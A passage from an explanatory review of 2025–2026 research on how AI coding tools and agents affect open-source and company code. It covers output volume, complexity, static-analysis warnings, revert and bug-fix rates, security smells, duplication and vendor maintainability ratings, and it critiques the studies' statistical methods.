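An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The coefficients are differences between logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and stop a few giant projects from dominating the average. In the invented example, the adopters' warnings grew by a factor of 1.56 and the controls' by 1.20. The natural logarithms of those factors are 0.445 and 0.182, and the difference is 0.262. To turn a coefficient back into a percentage, raise e (about 2.718) to that power and subtract 1:

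- In the invented example, e^0.262 = 1.30, a rise of 30%.
- For complexity in projects with no earlier AI tool, e^0.299 = 1.349, a rise of 34.9%.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), which applies difference-in-differences to the launch of GitHub Copilot, reports a 42.9% decrease in commits by core contributors. The correct figure is 30%, because the coefficient is −0.357 and e^(−0.357) is 0.70. The 42.9% comes from the formula for a rise, and would be correct for an increase with a coefficient of 0.357.

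In projects where an agent was the first AI tool, the extra output lasted longer than it did with Cursor. These projects added roughly three times as many lines as predicted in the first month, and were still adding 49% to 109% more than predicted in the months up to the sixth. In projects where people already had an AI editor, commits rose by 16% to 28% for about three months and then fell. By the sixth month, those projects were adding about 61% fewer lines than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the AI editor had already delivered most of the available gains, and that these projects, which were larger and more popular, needed more time to review the agents' code.

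Complexity rose in both groups. In projects that adopted the agent first, it was about 21% higher than predicted in the first month and 49% higher by the fifth.

The evidence on warnings is weaker than Agarwal and colleagues suggest in their summary. They write that warnings rose by roughly 18% and complexity by 39% whether or not a project had used AI before. Those figures match simple averages of the two groups' percentages, which give the group of 117 projects as much weight as the group of 401. In the group of 117, the rise in warnings is not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 49% (standard error 0.114).

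In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was also significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request, so agents cannot have caused that gap. The AI editor may have caused it, or the projects may have been entering a busy period that also made agents attractive. Agarwal and colleagues describe such early gaps as isolated but "concerning", and say the gaps reflect consistent differences between adopters and controls. The 42.9% rise in complexity may therefore include growth that was already under way.

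Like He and colleagues, they measured total complexity and adjusted for lines of code, but they did not run a second model to separate the effect of size, so their results do not show whether agents' code was more complex per line.

### How far the results depend on the method

He and colleagues repeated their analysis on several subsets of the Cursor data. In 379 projects where the people who edited Cursor's settings had made at least 80% of the commits, warnings and complexity rose more than in the full sample, as one would expect if Cursor were the cause. The rises were smaller but still present when the researchers kept only months with at least 10 commits, so projects that became inactive do not explain them. The pattern was similar in JavaScript, Python and Go, and in projects with and without signs of other AI tools.

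Changing the statistical method made a much bigger difference. The main method, by Borusyak and colleagues, pools data from all the months without Cursor to make one prediction. Two-way fixed effects, an older method, can give wrong results when projects adopt at different times, because it sometimes uses earlier adopters as controls for later ones. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method compares each month's adopters separately with projects that have not yet adopted, then averages the results.

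| Average change after adopting Cursor | Borusyak and colleagues (main method) | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | +17.8%* | −0.7% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6%* | +82.7%* | +53.6%* |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3%* | +18.5%* | −10.5% |
| Code complexity | +41.6%* | +26.0%* | −3.8% |

All three methods show that projects added more code. The third method shows small falls in warnings and complexity that chance could explain. He and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Many of the monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects, which makes the separate comparisons noisy. The method also adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption, while the other two adjust for up-to-date figures, including current size.

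Noise is unlikely to fully explain the difference in results. Judging by its standard errors, the third method is consistent with a rise of at most about 14% in warnings and 20% in complexity, well below the main estimates. Adjusting for size differently doesn't obviously explain it either, because if Cursor had simply made codebases bigger, a method that ignores current size should have found a larger rise in the totals. He and colleagues prefer their main method because it avoids the known bias of the older one, uses more of the data, and showed no significant gap between the groups before adoption. They still advise "appropriate caution" about the quality results. Agarwal and colleagues report only the main method, which gave the largest rises in the Cursor data.

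Hidden AI use affects both papers, because a control project only has to show no trace of the tool. AIDev's human comparison group has the same problem. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace and found that each kind misses most of the activity. Searching only pull requests, for instance, misses 79% of the projects whose commits show Claude Code use. If a fifth of the controls used the same tool undetected and with the same effect, the measured difference would be about a fifth too small. For this reason, He and colleagues describe their results as the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already used, not as a comparison with programming without AI.

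After these checks, the evidence that AI made code worse is mixed. The evidence is good that Cursor and agents brought a surge of new code, and reasonable but disputed that total warnings and complexity rose too. The evidence that the average line got worse is thin, with a 9% effect on complexity and none on warnings. Lenarduzzi and colleagues also found that SonarQube's warnings predict faults poorly, so a 30% rise in warnings does not mean that users met 30% more bugs. But the total amount of code matters to maintainers, whatever the quality of each line, because they have to understand code before changing it.

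### Later studies

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) applied the main method to 74 Java projects that had adopted agent-style tools, mostly Claude Code, and 77 controls. It counted architectural smells, which are flaws in how the large parts of a program depend on each other, such as two parts that each need the other to work, so that nobody can change one without touching both.

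Over six months, the adopters' code grew by 12.8% compared with the controls, while the number of smells stayed about the same (+1.1%, p = 0.82). Smells per 1,000 lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there was more code. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading the fall as an improvement and recommend that researchers report totals and project size separately.

They suggest, but have not tested, that their result fits with that of He and colleagues because AI tools write complicated code inside each part of a program without tangling the parts together. They also argue that the Cursor projects' code got worse per line, because warnings rose by 30% and lines by only 28.6%. That comparison is invalid because the 28.6% is the rise in lines added each month, not in the size of the codebase.

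Averages can also hide differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) went back to the projects that had adopted agents, with the same data up to November 2025, and checked which contained written instructions for AI tools. These files set out coding conventions and rules such as "never use magic numbers", which would have prohibited the unexplained 1.2 in the bookshop's refunds page.

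| Change after adopting an agent, in projects with no earlier AI tool | No instruction files | Instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Projects with instructions added more code and accumulated less complexity, but this does not show that the instructions caused the difference. Only 3.8% of the projects with instructions had committed their instruction files before the month they adopted an agent. Teams that write instructions may also review code more strictly or use better models. Warnings were already elevated before adoption in the projects without instructions. The gap in complexity could also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.3 times its standard error if the two estimates are treated as independent. Denisov-Blanch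 and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test. Even in the projects with instructions, complexity rose by more than a quarter.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead identified AI use from the chat logs that some developers save alongside their code, using logs up to March 2026. It compared 608 projects before and after the first saved chat. Average commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7 a month. In a subset of 114 more mature projects, commits rose briefly and then declined, as with Cursor. There was no broad sign of falling quality. Automatic builds and tests failed about as often as before (27.4% against 29.1%), and bug fixes made up a larger share of commits mainly because there were fewer commits. However, projects took an average of 29.4 days to resolve an issue, up from 10.5. The comparison has no control group, so it cannot separate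 the effect of AI from the tendency of many open-source projects to slow down as they age.

The strongest evidence that extra output can last comes from a company, Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers there who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, an agent that works from a text terminal, in the second week of January 2026. They predicted these engineers' output from that of colleagues who never used either tool, a method similar to difference-in-differences. Up to the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance. When they tested the method by pretending that the tools had arrived in October 2025, they found no effect.

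Murphy-Hill and colleagues think the tools of 2026 may simply be better than the Cursor of 2024 and 2025. They also point out that He and colleagues averaged over whole projects, including people who barely used the tool. The two settings differ too, because volunteers can drop a frustrating tool more easily than employees whose company encourages its use. Microsoft sells one of the two agents that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, and a count of merged pull requests rises when people split their work into smaller pieces. The study did not measure warnings or complexity, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed problems of that kind.

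## What happened to agent-written code after it was merged

Project-wide measurements cannot show which lines later needed repair or who wrote them, so several groups of researchers have followed individual changes and files for months after the merge. On most of their measures, code from AI tools did about as well as code from people. The clearest exception is bug fixing, which changed agents' lines about 50% more often than people's in the most detailed of these analyses.

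### How often projects reverted agents' changes

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 37,623 pull requests from the popular part of the AIDev collection, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them and people opened the other 4,027. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file it changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for signs of a revert.

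| Author of the change | Merged changes followed | Share reverted | Odds ratio against people (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

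The odds of a revert are the share of changes that projects reverted divided by the share they kept. The odds are 6.1 / 93.9 = 0.065 for Codex and 11.5 / 88.5 = 0.130 for people, so the odds ratio is 0.50. Codex's revert rate is 53% of the human rate (6.1% against 11.5%), and this figure is close to the odds ratio when reverts are uncommon. Codex and Devin are the only agents whose revert rates differ from the human rate by more than chance would easily explain.

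The method for spotting reverts is crude. Kraishan looked for commit messages worded like a revert, and only in the history of the most-changed file. If a team merges a Codex change to a settings file and later reverts a colleague's edit to another line of that file, the method counts the Codex change as reverted. Busy files will therefore tend to collect more recorded reverts, whoever wrote the original change. Kraishan acknowledges that the method also misses bad changes that developers quietly rewrite.

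The comparison between Codex and humans is also loose because they worked partly on different projects. All the human pull requests came from 810 repositories that agents also contributed to, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories. Even if Codex had opened all 9,750, at least 8,006 of its 17,756 changes in the table (45%) would have come from projects with no human changes in the sample. Projects differ in how they undo mistakes. A lone developer may patch a bad change that a large team would revert, so part of Codex's advantage may come from the kind of project that used it.

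No one assigned tasks to agents and people at random. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that teams mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined work. Reviewers accepted agents' changes to documentation, build settings and dependency lists at high rates, but were less consistent about work that required a broad understanding of the project. Changes for easy tasks are less likely to be reverted, whoever writes them. Different agents may also have had different tasks. In Kraishan's data, projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 76% of people's and 54% of Devin's. Devin's changes did worse both at review and after merging, which could mean that Devin wrote worse code or that people gave it harder tasks.

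To account for differences between projects, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people, drawing equal numbers of each from every repository and period. They used popular Python projects and data up to November 2025, and traced which changes had introduced bugs found later. Agents' changes were about as likely as people's to have introduced a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences could be chance. This is reasonable evidence that, for the work teams chose to give agents, the typical agent change of 2025 was no buggier than a human one from the same project.

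### A churn score that rewards long changes

Kraishan also measured churn, using this formula:

churn = 100 × follow-up commits to the most-changed file within 90 days ÷ lines changed in the pull request

Claude Code had by far the lowest median score, 0.5 against 5.3 for people. But the formula divides by the number of lines changed, and the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. If both needed three follow-up commits, the human pull request would score 100 × 3 / 52 = 5.8 and Claude Code's would score 100 × 3 / 495 = 0.6.

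Multiplying the median scores by the median lengths gives roughly 2.8 follow-up commits for people and 2.5 for Claude Code, so almost all of the tenfold gap comes from dividing by length. In the plain counts, Claude Code and Cursor had slightly fewer follow-up commits than people and Codex had slightly more, but these differences were negligible. Only Copilot had clearly fewer.

Kraishan concludes that no agent imposed a measurably higher upkeep burden per line than people did. That is correct, but a maintainer's workload depends on the number of follow-ups, and these are no easier when the original change was long. Not all follow-up commits are upkeep, since some add new features that the team had always planned for the same file.

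### Security smells

A security smell is a pattern in code that often indicates a security weakness, such as a password written directly into a program. Kraishan searched the added lines in 8,933 pull requests for eight kinds of smell and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The largest gap was in passwords and access keys left in the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's.

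The share of changes with a smell varied more between products than those averages suggest: 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. The pooled 2.9% mostly reflects Codex, which supplied 59% of the agents' changes in this analysis. The Claude Code figure comes from only 241 changes, about 23 of which had a smell, and a change of 495 lines has many more chances to contain one than a change of 52. Per added line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible, although Claude Code was still slightly above the human level.

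Searching text for patterns also cannot confirm that an attacker could exploit what it finds. One of Kraishan's early patterns matched ordinary lines that load other files, which inflated the count of that kind of smell about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected the pattern.

Newer data from a more thorough scanner suggest the opposite. Xia and Miller ran Semgrep, a program that checks source code against a large set of security rules, on commits from May 2025 to May 2026. Per changed line, agents' commits introduced 14% more findings than people's, and serious findings were 51% more common. Agents' commits also added slightly more outside components with known vulnerabilities. The scanners, projects and mix of agents all differed from Kraishan's, so the two results do not show that agents' security got worse over time. But because the results conflict, it is unsafe to conclude that agents write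 more secure code than people.

### Bug fixes on agents' lines

Xia and Miller avoided the problem of busy files by tracking each line, whether an agent or a person added it, until a later commit changed or deleted it or the year ended. They then sorted the later commits by purpose, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or tidying the layout.

Counting every kind of later change, agents' lines and people's lines fared about the same. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agents, with a plausible range from 15% lower to 45% higher. The purposes differed, though:

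- Bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed or removed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.
- Commits that only adjusted style or formatting changed agents' lines at about half the human rate.

A count of all follow-up commits, like Kraishan's, cannot show this, because less tidying can offset more repair. Xia and Miller's comparison is better controlled than Kraishan's because they compared lines within the same repository and accounted for file type. It still doesn't account for task difficulty, and the range for bug fixes is wide, from 6% more to slightly over double.

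Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written, and people made the rest. The extra upkeep was about 6% greater for each additional 10 percentage points of a project's changes that were merged without review. Xia and Miller found this by comparing projects, so other habits of teams that skip review may explain it.

### Fewer commits to files that agents created

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular repositories by July 2025, and 508 files that people had created in the same repositories over the same period. They collected every later commit to those files up to the end of January 2026. They left out Codex because its commits do not carry its name.

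| Later commits | Files created by agents | Files created by people |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Adding features | 336 (21.8%) | 256 (15.1%) |
| Fixing bugs | 181 (11.7%) | 284 (16.8%) |
| Changing documentation | 166 (10.8%) | 275 (16.2%) |
| Made by people | 1,284 (83.2%) | 1,576 (93.0%) |

In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human-written files, and each commit changed a smaller share of the file. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period the agents' files had only 9% fewer commits, so the difference was mainly in the early weeks. Working habits might explain some of it, since a person often builds a new file over several commits, while an agent can do much of its revising before it submits anything.

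Sawada and colleagues suggest that agents' files may need less upkeep because the code is sound. The agents' files had 36% fewer bug fixes than the human files, which supports this explanation. But their method of sorting commits labels about 78% of them correctly, and Xia and Miller found more bug fixing on agents' lines in a larger sample that included Codex.

Another possibility is that developers avoid the files because they find them hard to understand, and build around them instead. This is plausible because, in the experiments on cognitive debt, people understood code less well when an AI had written it for them. However, developers added features to the agents' files 31% more often than to the human-written ones, which they would be unlikely to do if they were avoiding them.

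Another possible explanation is that nobody runs some of the code. A file that nobody uses will produce no bug reports, however bad it is. The extra features count against this explanation too, although a few heavily used files could account for most of them while the rest go unused. Sawada and colleagues did not measure how often the files ran. Logs from running software would help to separate files that work well from files that nobody uses, but open-source repositories rarely contain them.

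The extra features may be a sign of weakness. Sawada and colleagues think agents' first versions often leave out part of what the project needs, which people then have to add. They also point out that developers may keep agents away from critical files. People still do most of the upkeep, and agents made only 17% of the later commits to files that agents had created, at least up to January 2026.

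### A larger comparison of code in real repositories

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a bigger and broader sample in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub up to the end of 2025 for comments crediting code to an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and collected 36,855 AI-written functions and other small units, plus 7,471 whole files. Most of the sample came from ChatGPT, so the results mainly describe code that people requested from a chatbot and pasted in.

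For each piece of AI code, the researchers looked for human code of similar length (within 20%) in the same repository and programming language, from before the repository's first credited use of AI. This largely avoids the hidden AI use that affects AIDev's human group, because much of the older code predates AI tools or their wide use.

Across 77 measures, including complexity, nesting and the links between parts of a program, the differences between AI and human code were mostly tiny. AI code had more comments and less duplicated code (14% of lines, against 28% in human code). CodeQL, a program that searches for bugs and security weaknesses, raised 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.6 for human code. The rates of the most serious alerts were equal, at about 0.5 per 1,000 lines.

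The averages hide differences between programming languages. AI code had more alerts than human code in C, for example, and fewer in Python and Java. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compared human code with code from several AI models, reports the opposite for serious security findings in C, with more in human code. Rankings by language are therefore not yet reliable.

Mao and colleagues think AI code in real projects looks so much like human code because developers review it, ask for corrections and adapt it before they commit it. Earlier tests of raw AI output found larger differences.

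Commits with AI code were smaller than human ones and needed only slightly more attention in the first week. But after 30 and 90 days, people had returned to the files more often, changed more lines and taken longer to reach a stable version than with human commits. Follow-up fixes were also slightly more likely. The averages were low, which suggests that a minority of commits caused most of the extra work.

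The way Mao and colleagues chose the human code may explain part of the extra follow-up work on AI code. They took human code only from stable periods, when a project's size was changing little, but placed no such limit on the AI code. Files tend to need fewer follow-ups when a project is quiet, so the finding of extra follow-up work is less certain than the finding that the code itself is similar.

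### Eighty-seven kinds of fault

None of these comparisons describes what goes wrong when AI code fails. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, built a catalogue of faults from three sources:

- 230 commits, made between 2022 and October 2025, whose messages blamed an AI tool for the problem they fixed
- 453 exchanges in shared ChatGPT conversations in which the user or the chatbot acknowledged a mistake
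- interviews with 20 people who program with AI tools

They sorted the faults into 87 types within eight categories. Fifty of the types were missing from five earlier catalogues, which relied on test exercises instead of real projects. The six categories below make up about 90% of the cases.

| Category | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program does the wrong thing | 39% | Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically, though nobody had asked for it |
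| The code does not build or run | 25% | ChatGPT called a function that did not exist, and later brought back the same error |
| The code is hard to maintain | 12% | ChatGPT rewrote a component that the project already had |
| Settings and outside components | 6% | ChatGPT repeatedly mishandled the file in which a Go program lists the outside code it needs |
| Slow or wasteful code | 4% | A wrong setting made a styling tool scan the whole project |
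| Poor tests | 4% | ChatGPT forgot a function it had written earlier and guessed what the tests should expect |

Some of the faults look normal in the code. In one project, Copilot updated a security library from version 3.5.1 to 3.5.2 and changed the checksum, a long string of characters that confirms a download is genuine. Copilot got the version right but made up the checksum, so the program would have downloaded the correct file and then rejected it. A reviewer could not have spotted the mistake without looking up the real checksum.

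Where Tufano and colleagues could identify a cause, they attributed 116 faults to the model and 70 to the user's prompt. The model's most common errors were losing context in long conversations, using functions that did not exist and not following instructions. Prompts most often lacked a requirement. All 20 interviewees said their own prompts had caused some of the problems.

Developers evidently catch many faults before they commit the code. Wrong overall approaches appeared 54 times in the conversations but only 7 times in the commits, and invented functions or attributes appeared 47 times in the conversations and 15 times in the commits. This fits Mao and colleagues' suggestion that human filtering makes merged AI code resemble human code. Counts of reverts and later fixes don't include the effort this filtering takes. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees had at some point abandoned an AI's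 solution entirely, and nine mentioned the constant need to check and debug.

The catalogue lists kinds of fault but cannot show how common they are. It has no human comparison group, and eight of the interviewees thought many of the faults resembled those that people make. The sample also leans towards faults that someone noticed and attributed to AI. Problems that develop slowly, such as a design becoming hard to change, are less likely to appear in a commit message.

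### How ordinary changes add up to a more complicated project

These results and the project-level estimates, in which complexity rose by more than a third after projects adopted Cursor or coding agents, can both be true because these results describe the average code change and the project-level estimates describe a running total. In the invented example below, agents have a much lower revert rate than people and the same complexity per change.

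| Invented example | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged per month | 100 | 180 |
| Share reverted | 12% | 6% |
| Changes reverted per month | 12 | about 11 |
| Changes that remain, per month | 88 | about 169 |
| Complexity points added by each remaining change | 10 | 10 |
| Total complexity after six months, starting from 10,000 | 15,280 | about 20,150 |

The project with agents has fewer reverts, even in absolute terms, and ends up 32% more complex. The low revert rate adds to the total complexity because more of the new code stays. If each change made with an agent were 10% simpler, the project would still end up 25% more complex. The 80% increase in merged changes is close to the 77% increase in lines that Agarwal and colleagues measured in projects where an agent was the first AI tool.

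Volume may not be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues still found a 9% rise in complexity with Cursor after adjusting for size. Comparisons of single changes could miss such a rise.

Mao and colleagues compared pieces of code of similar length, so they could not have detected a tool that uses more code than a person would for the same job. Simple functions can also add up to a complicated program. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, every AI model wrote functions with roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of human ones. But ten functions with a complexity of 2 each would add 20 points to a project, more than the 16 added by four functions with a complexity of 4 each.

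Another is the surrounding code. Kraishan counted branches in the lines that each change added. If an agent inserts one "if" deep inside existing branches, that counts as a single new branch, but SonarQube, which both project-level analyses used, gives it a higher score because it is nested. Similarly, a new component may be good in itself and still duplicate one elsewhere in the project, as in the catalogue's example.

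Small problems can also build up when nobody removes them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits that carried an AI tool's mark, in 6,299 repositories. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced a detectable problem, but together they introduced 484,366, and 22.7% of the problems that could be tracked were still in the latest version of the code. The number of unresolved problems grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026, as the number of AI commits rose sharply.

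That total overstates the harm because it leaves out the older problems that the same commits removed. AI commits introduced 432,748 code smells and removed 439,817, a small net improvement. But they added more errors than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems. The code smell result is hard to reconcile with the 30% rise in warnings after projects adopted Cursor, but Liu and colleagues used different checkers, and they credited a commit that rewrote old code with removing every smell in that code. They had no human comparison group, so we can't tell from the 9.1% whether people would have done better.

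The line-by-line results can be used to roughly estimate the combined effect of quality and volume. If people add 100,000 lines to a project, bug fixes would change 2,700 of them within 180 days at Xia and Miller's rate. If agents instead wrote all the new code and produced 80% more of it, bug fixes would change 4.0% of 180,000 lines, or 7,200. That is about 2.7 times as much repair work, and the extra volume would contribute more to the increase than the higher rate of bug fixes per line.

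## Duplicated and refactored code in company repositories

Most of the evidence so far comes from open-source projects because companies keep their code private. Firms that sell code analysis can see private code, and two of them, GitClear and the Software Improvement Group, supply the most quoted figures on AI's effect on it. GitClear tracks yearly shifts in the mix of code changes, while the Software Improvement Group rates whole systems.

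### How GitClear sorts changed lines

GitClear sells a platform that measures programmers' output and technical debt. It compares each commit with the code that was there before and sorts the changed lines by what happened to them. In the bookshop's code, the main categories would look like this:

- **Added:** a programmer writes a gift-voucher page from scratch.
- **Copied:** the programmer puts the same tax calculation into the voucher page and a new subscriptions page.
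- **Moved:** the programmer takes the tax calculation out of the checkout and puts it in one shared function that every page can use.
- **Rewritten:** the programmer changes the 1.2 in an existing line to 1.05.

GitClear treats moved lines as the main sign of refactoring, because programmers who tidy code often move a piece of it to where other parts of the program can share it.

For its 2026 report, GitClear worked with GitKraken, which makes tools for managing repositories, and analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main results:

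| Measure | What GitClear counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Runs of five or more meaningful lines that repeat | +81% |
| Moved code | Existing lines that programmers move elsewhere | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Changes to code that nobody had touched for over 12 months | −74% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Error masking | Code that hides unexpected errors | +47% |

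Suppose the bookshop's refund function receives an order with no price. It should stop and report the problem so that someone can find out why the price is missing. If it masks the error instead, it treats the missing price as zero and carries on, so the customer gets no refund and nobody at the shop knows. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive and the report's author, thinks AI tools write such code because it never visibly fails. But the measure counts all code that intercepts errors, and some of that code is there for good reason. Harding says maintainers will have to work out which of it is justified.

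### Why copied code costs more later

The bookshop's programmer missed one of three copies of a tax calculation, and the risk of missing one grows with the number of copies. Suppose a travel site calculates the length of a stay in five places: the search page, the price, the invoice, the cancellation form and the hotel's calendar. The calculation goes wrong when the clocks go forward, because that day has only 23 hours, and a guest complains about an invoice.

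After correcting the invoice, the programmer has to find, correct and test the other four copies. If the programmer has a 90% chance of finding each copy, the chance of finding all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. About one time in three, the bug remains in at least one copy and causes a new complaint, which a colleague may investigate from the beginning. The copies are harder to find once they differ. Harding describes teams that discover "five different implementations of the same thing that are similar yet different", and a text search for one version will not find the others.

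An InfoWorld article that GitClear quotes on its press page links copied blocks to 15% to 50% more defects. This is a correlation, and it may arise because rushed teams both copy more and make more mistakes. Sharing code also has drawbacks. A mistake in a shared function would break all five parts of the travel site, and if hotels later wanted to count nights differently from the invoice, separate copies would be easier to change.

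### Whether AI caused the change

GitClear's earlier editions inferred AI's role from when code was written. According to the slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), the company took each year's level of AI use from Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys, and only began collecting data directly from AI providers in late 2025. The 2026 report identifies AI-assisted commits, which make up a quarter of the total, but the figures in the table compare all code from one period with all code from another, whether or not AI helped write it.

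AI-assisted commits, at a quarter of the total, are too few to explain the fall in moved code. If the 70% fall refers to moved lines as a share of all changed lines, as in earlier editions, and AI-assisted commits moved no code, the share would fall by only 25% with everyone else refactoring as before. For a 70% fall, the share in the other commits would also have to fall by 60%, unless AI-assisted commits were about seven times as long as the rest. Either a lot of AI use went unrecorded, which is likely, or programmers were refactoring less for other reasons.

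Other explanations are possible. Technology companies cut many jobs in 2022 and 2023, which left the remaining staff less time to tidy code. Companies that start new products have little old code to refactor. The sample also changed. LeadDev reported that the edition before last covered 211 million changed lines from private repositories and 25 large open-source projects, about a third of the 2026 total. However, a comparison that begins in 2023 may understate AI's effect, because Copilot and ChatGPT were already in use by then.

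The size of the rise in duplication also depends on the edition. GitClear reported an eightfold increase during 2024 in blocks of five or more lines that duplicate nearby code, but its 2026 edition reports a rise of only 81% since 2023. If both editions used the same measure on the same kind of sample, duplication would have fallen by about three-quarters after 2024. Harding says it is still rising, but more slowly, so the definition or the sample must have changed. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than any one figure.

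The share of moved lines can also fall when developers refactor as much as before but add more new code. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* gives the earlier results as a fall in moved lines from 25% of changes to less than 10%, and a rise in copied lines from 8% to 18%. If 25 of every 100 changed lines are moved ones and AI then adds 150 new lines, the same 25 make up only 10% of the total. However, GitClear estimates that the median developer's productivity rose by just 9% from 2022 to 2025, far less than the 2.5-fold growth in this example. Extra volume cannot explain the rise in the copied share either.

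The count may also miss some refactoring done by AI tools. A person usually moves code by cutting it and pasting it elsewhere unchanged. An AI tool may write a new version in the new place and delete the old one, which a line-by-line comparison would record as added and deleted code. It isn't possible to tell from GitClear's figures how often this happens.

A January 2026 GitClear study measured individual developers' AI use directly. Heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code (code that nobody deletes or rewrites within weeks) as non-users, and 9 times as much churn. Their churn per unit of durable code therefore ranged from slightly lower than non-users' to a little over twice as high. GitClear attributes much of the gap in output to the heaviest users already being among the most productive programmers.

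Another vendor, DX, measures developers' productivity at more than 500 companies, and its data point the other way. Its newsletter, Engineering Enablement, reports that developers' ratings of maintainability improved by 3.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while their confidence that their changes would not break anything fell by 6.1%. The two measures had previously moved together. One explanation is that an AI assistant makes unfamiliar code easier to follow but leaves developers less sure of what they are releasing, though a single quarter is too short to tell.

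### AI-written code in the Software Improvement Group's ratings

The Software Improvement Group sells Sigrid, a platform that rates companies' software from one to five stars for how easy it is to maintain. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding tools raise debt & security risks, SIG warns*, wrote that the company's latest findings came from an analysis of 30,000 enterprise systems. That is the size of the benchmark against which the company rates software. In the Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026), the results about AI have narrower foundations:

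| Finding about AI-written code | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| It makes up 1.9% of enterprise code in production | A classifier that covers Java, C# and Python |
| It is harder to maintain than human code, especially in large systems | Java systems analysed in early 2026 |
| It breaks security rules twice as often | 16 projects, generated from design documents with four AI models |
| Systems built by agents alone are very hard to maintain | Two such systems, and a third that people helped to build |

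The company identifies AI-written code by its style, using a classifier that it says is more than 95% accurate. The classifier uses more than 90 features, such as line length, indentation and blank lines. When AI code is rare, even a small error rate can distort the results. If the classifier wrongly flagged one human-written line in 100, those mistakes would come to about 1% of all code, or roughly half of the 1.9%. The company thinks 1.9% is more likely to be an underestimate, partly because the classifier covers only three languages. But the classifier can miss AI code and also wrongly flag human code, and every human-written line in the "AI" group blurs the comparison between AI and human code.

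AI also cannot be responsible for most of the hard-to-maintain code in the benchmark, because it wrote only about 2% of the code, while the Software Improvement Group rates 86% below its recommended four stars. A low pass rate is likely on this scale, since only the best 35% of reference systems get four or five stars.

The best-known case in the report is FastRender, a browser engine (the part of a web browser that turns code into a visible page). A swarm of agents run by Cursor wrote more than 3 million lines in a week, at an estimated cost of €10 million to €15 million in AI model fees. FastRender scored 1.1 out of 5 for maintainability and 2.2 for architecture (how well its large parts fit together). The Software Improvement Group equates the cost with 50 to 75 years of a developer's work at €150,000 a year, but at that rate the money would pay for 67 to 100 years.

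Another program that agents built alone, Claude's C Compiler, also scored like a legacy system. OpenClaw, which people and AI built together, scored much closer to what the company expects of software that can keep evolving. But these are three different programs, so the gap may not be due to human involvement. Cursor's agents were also attempting far more than a normal week's work, and the company did not check whether any of the three programs worked correctly. The analysis dates from March 2026, and newer models might do better.

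### Duplication in new code and in the whole codebase

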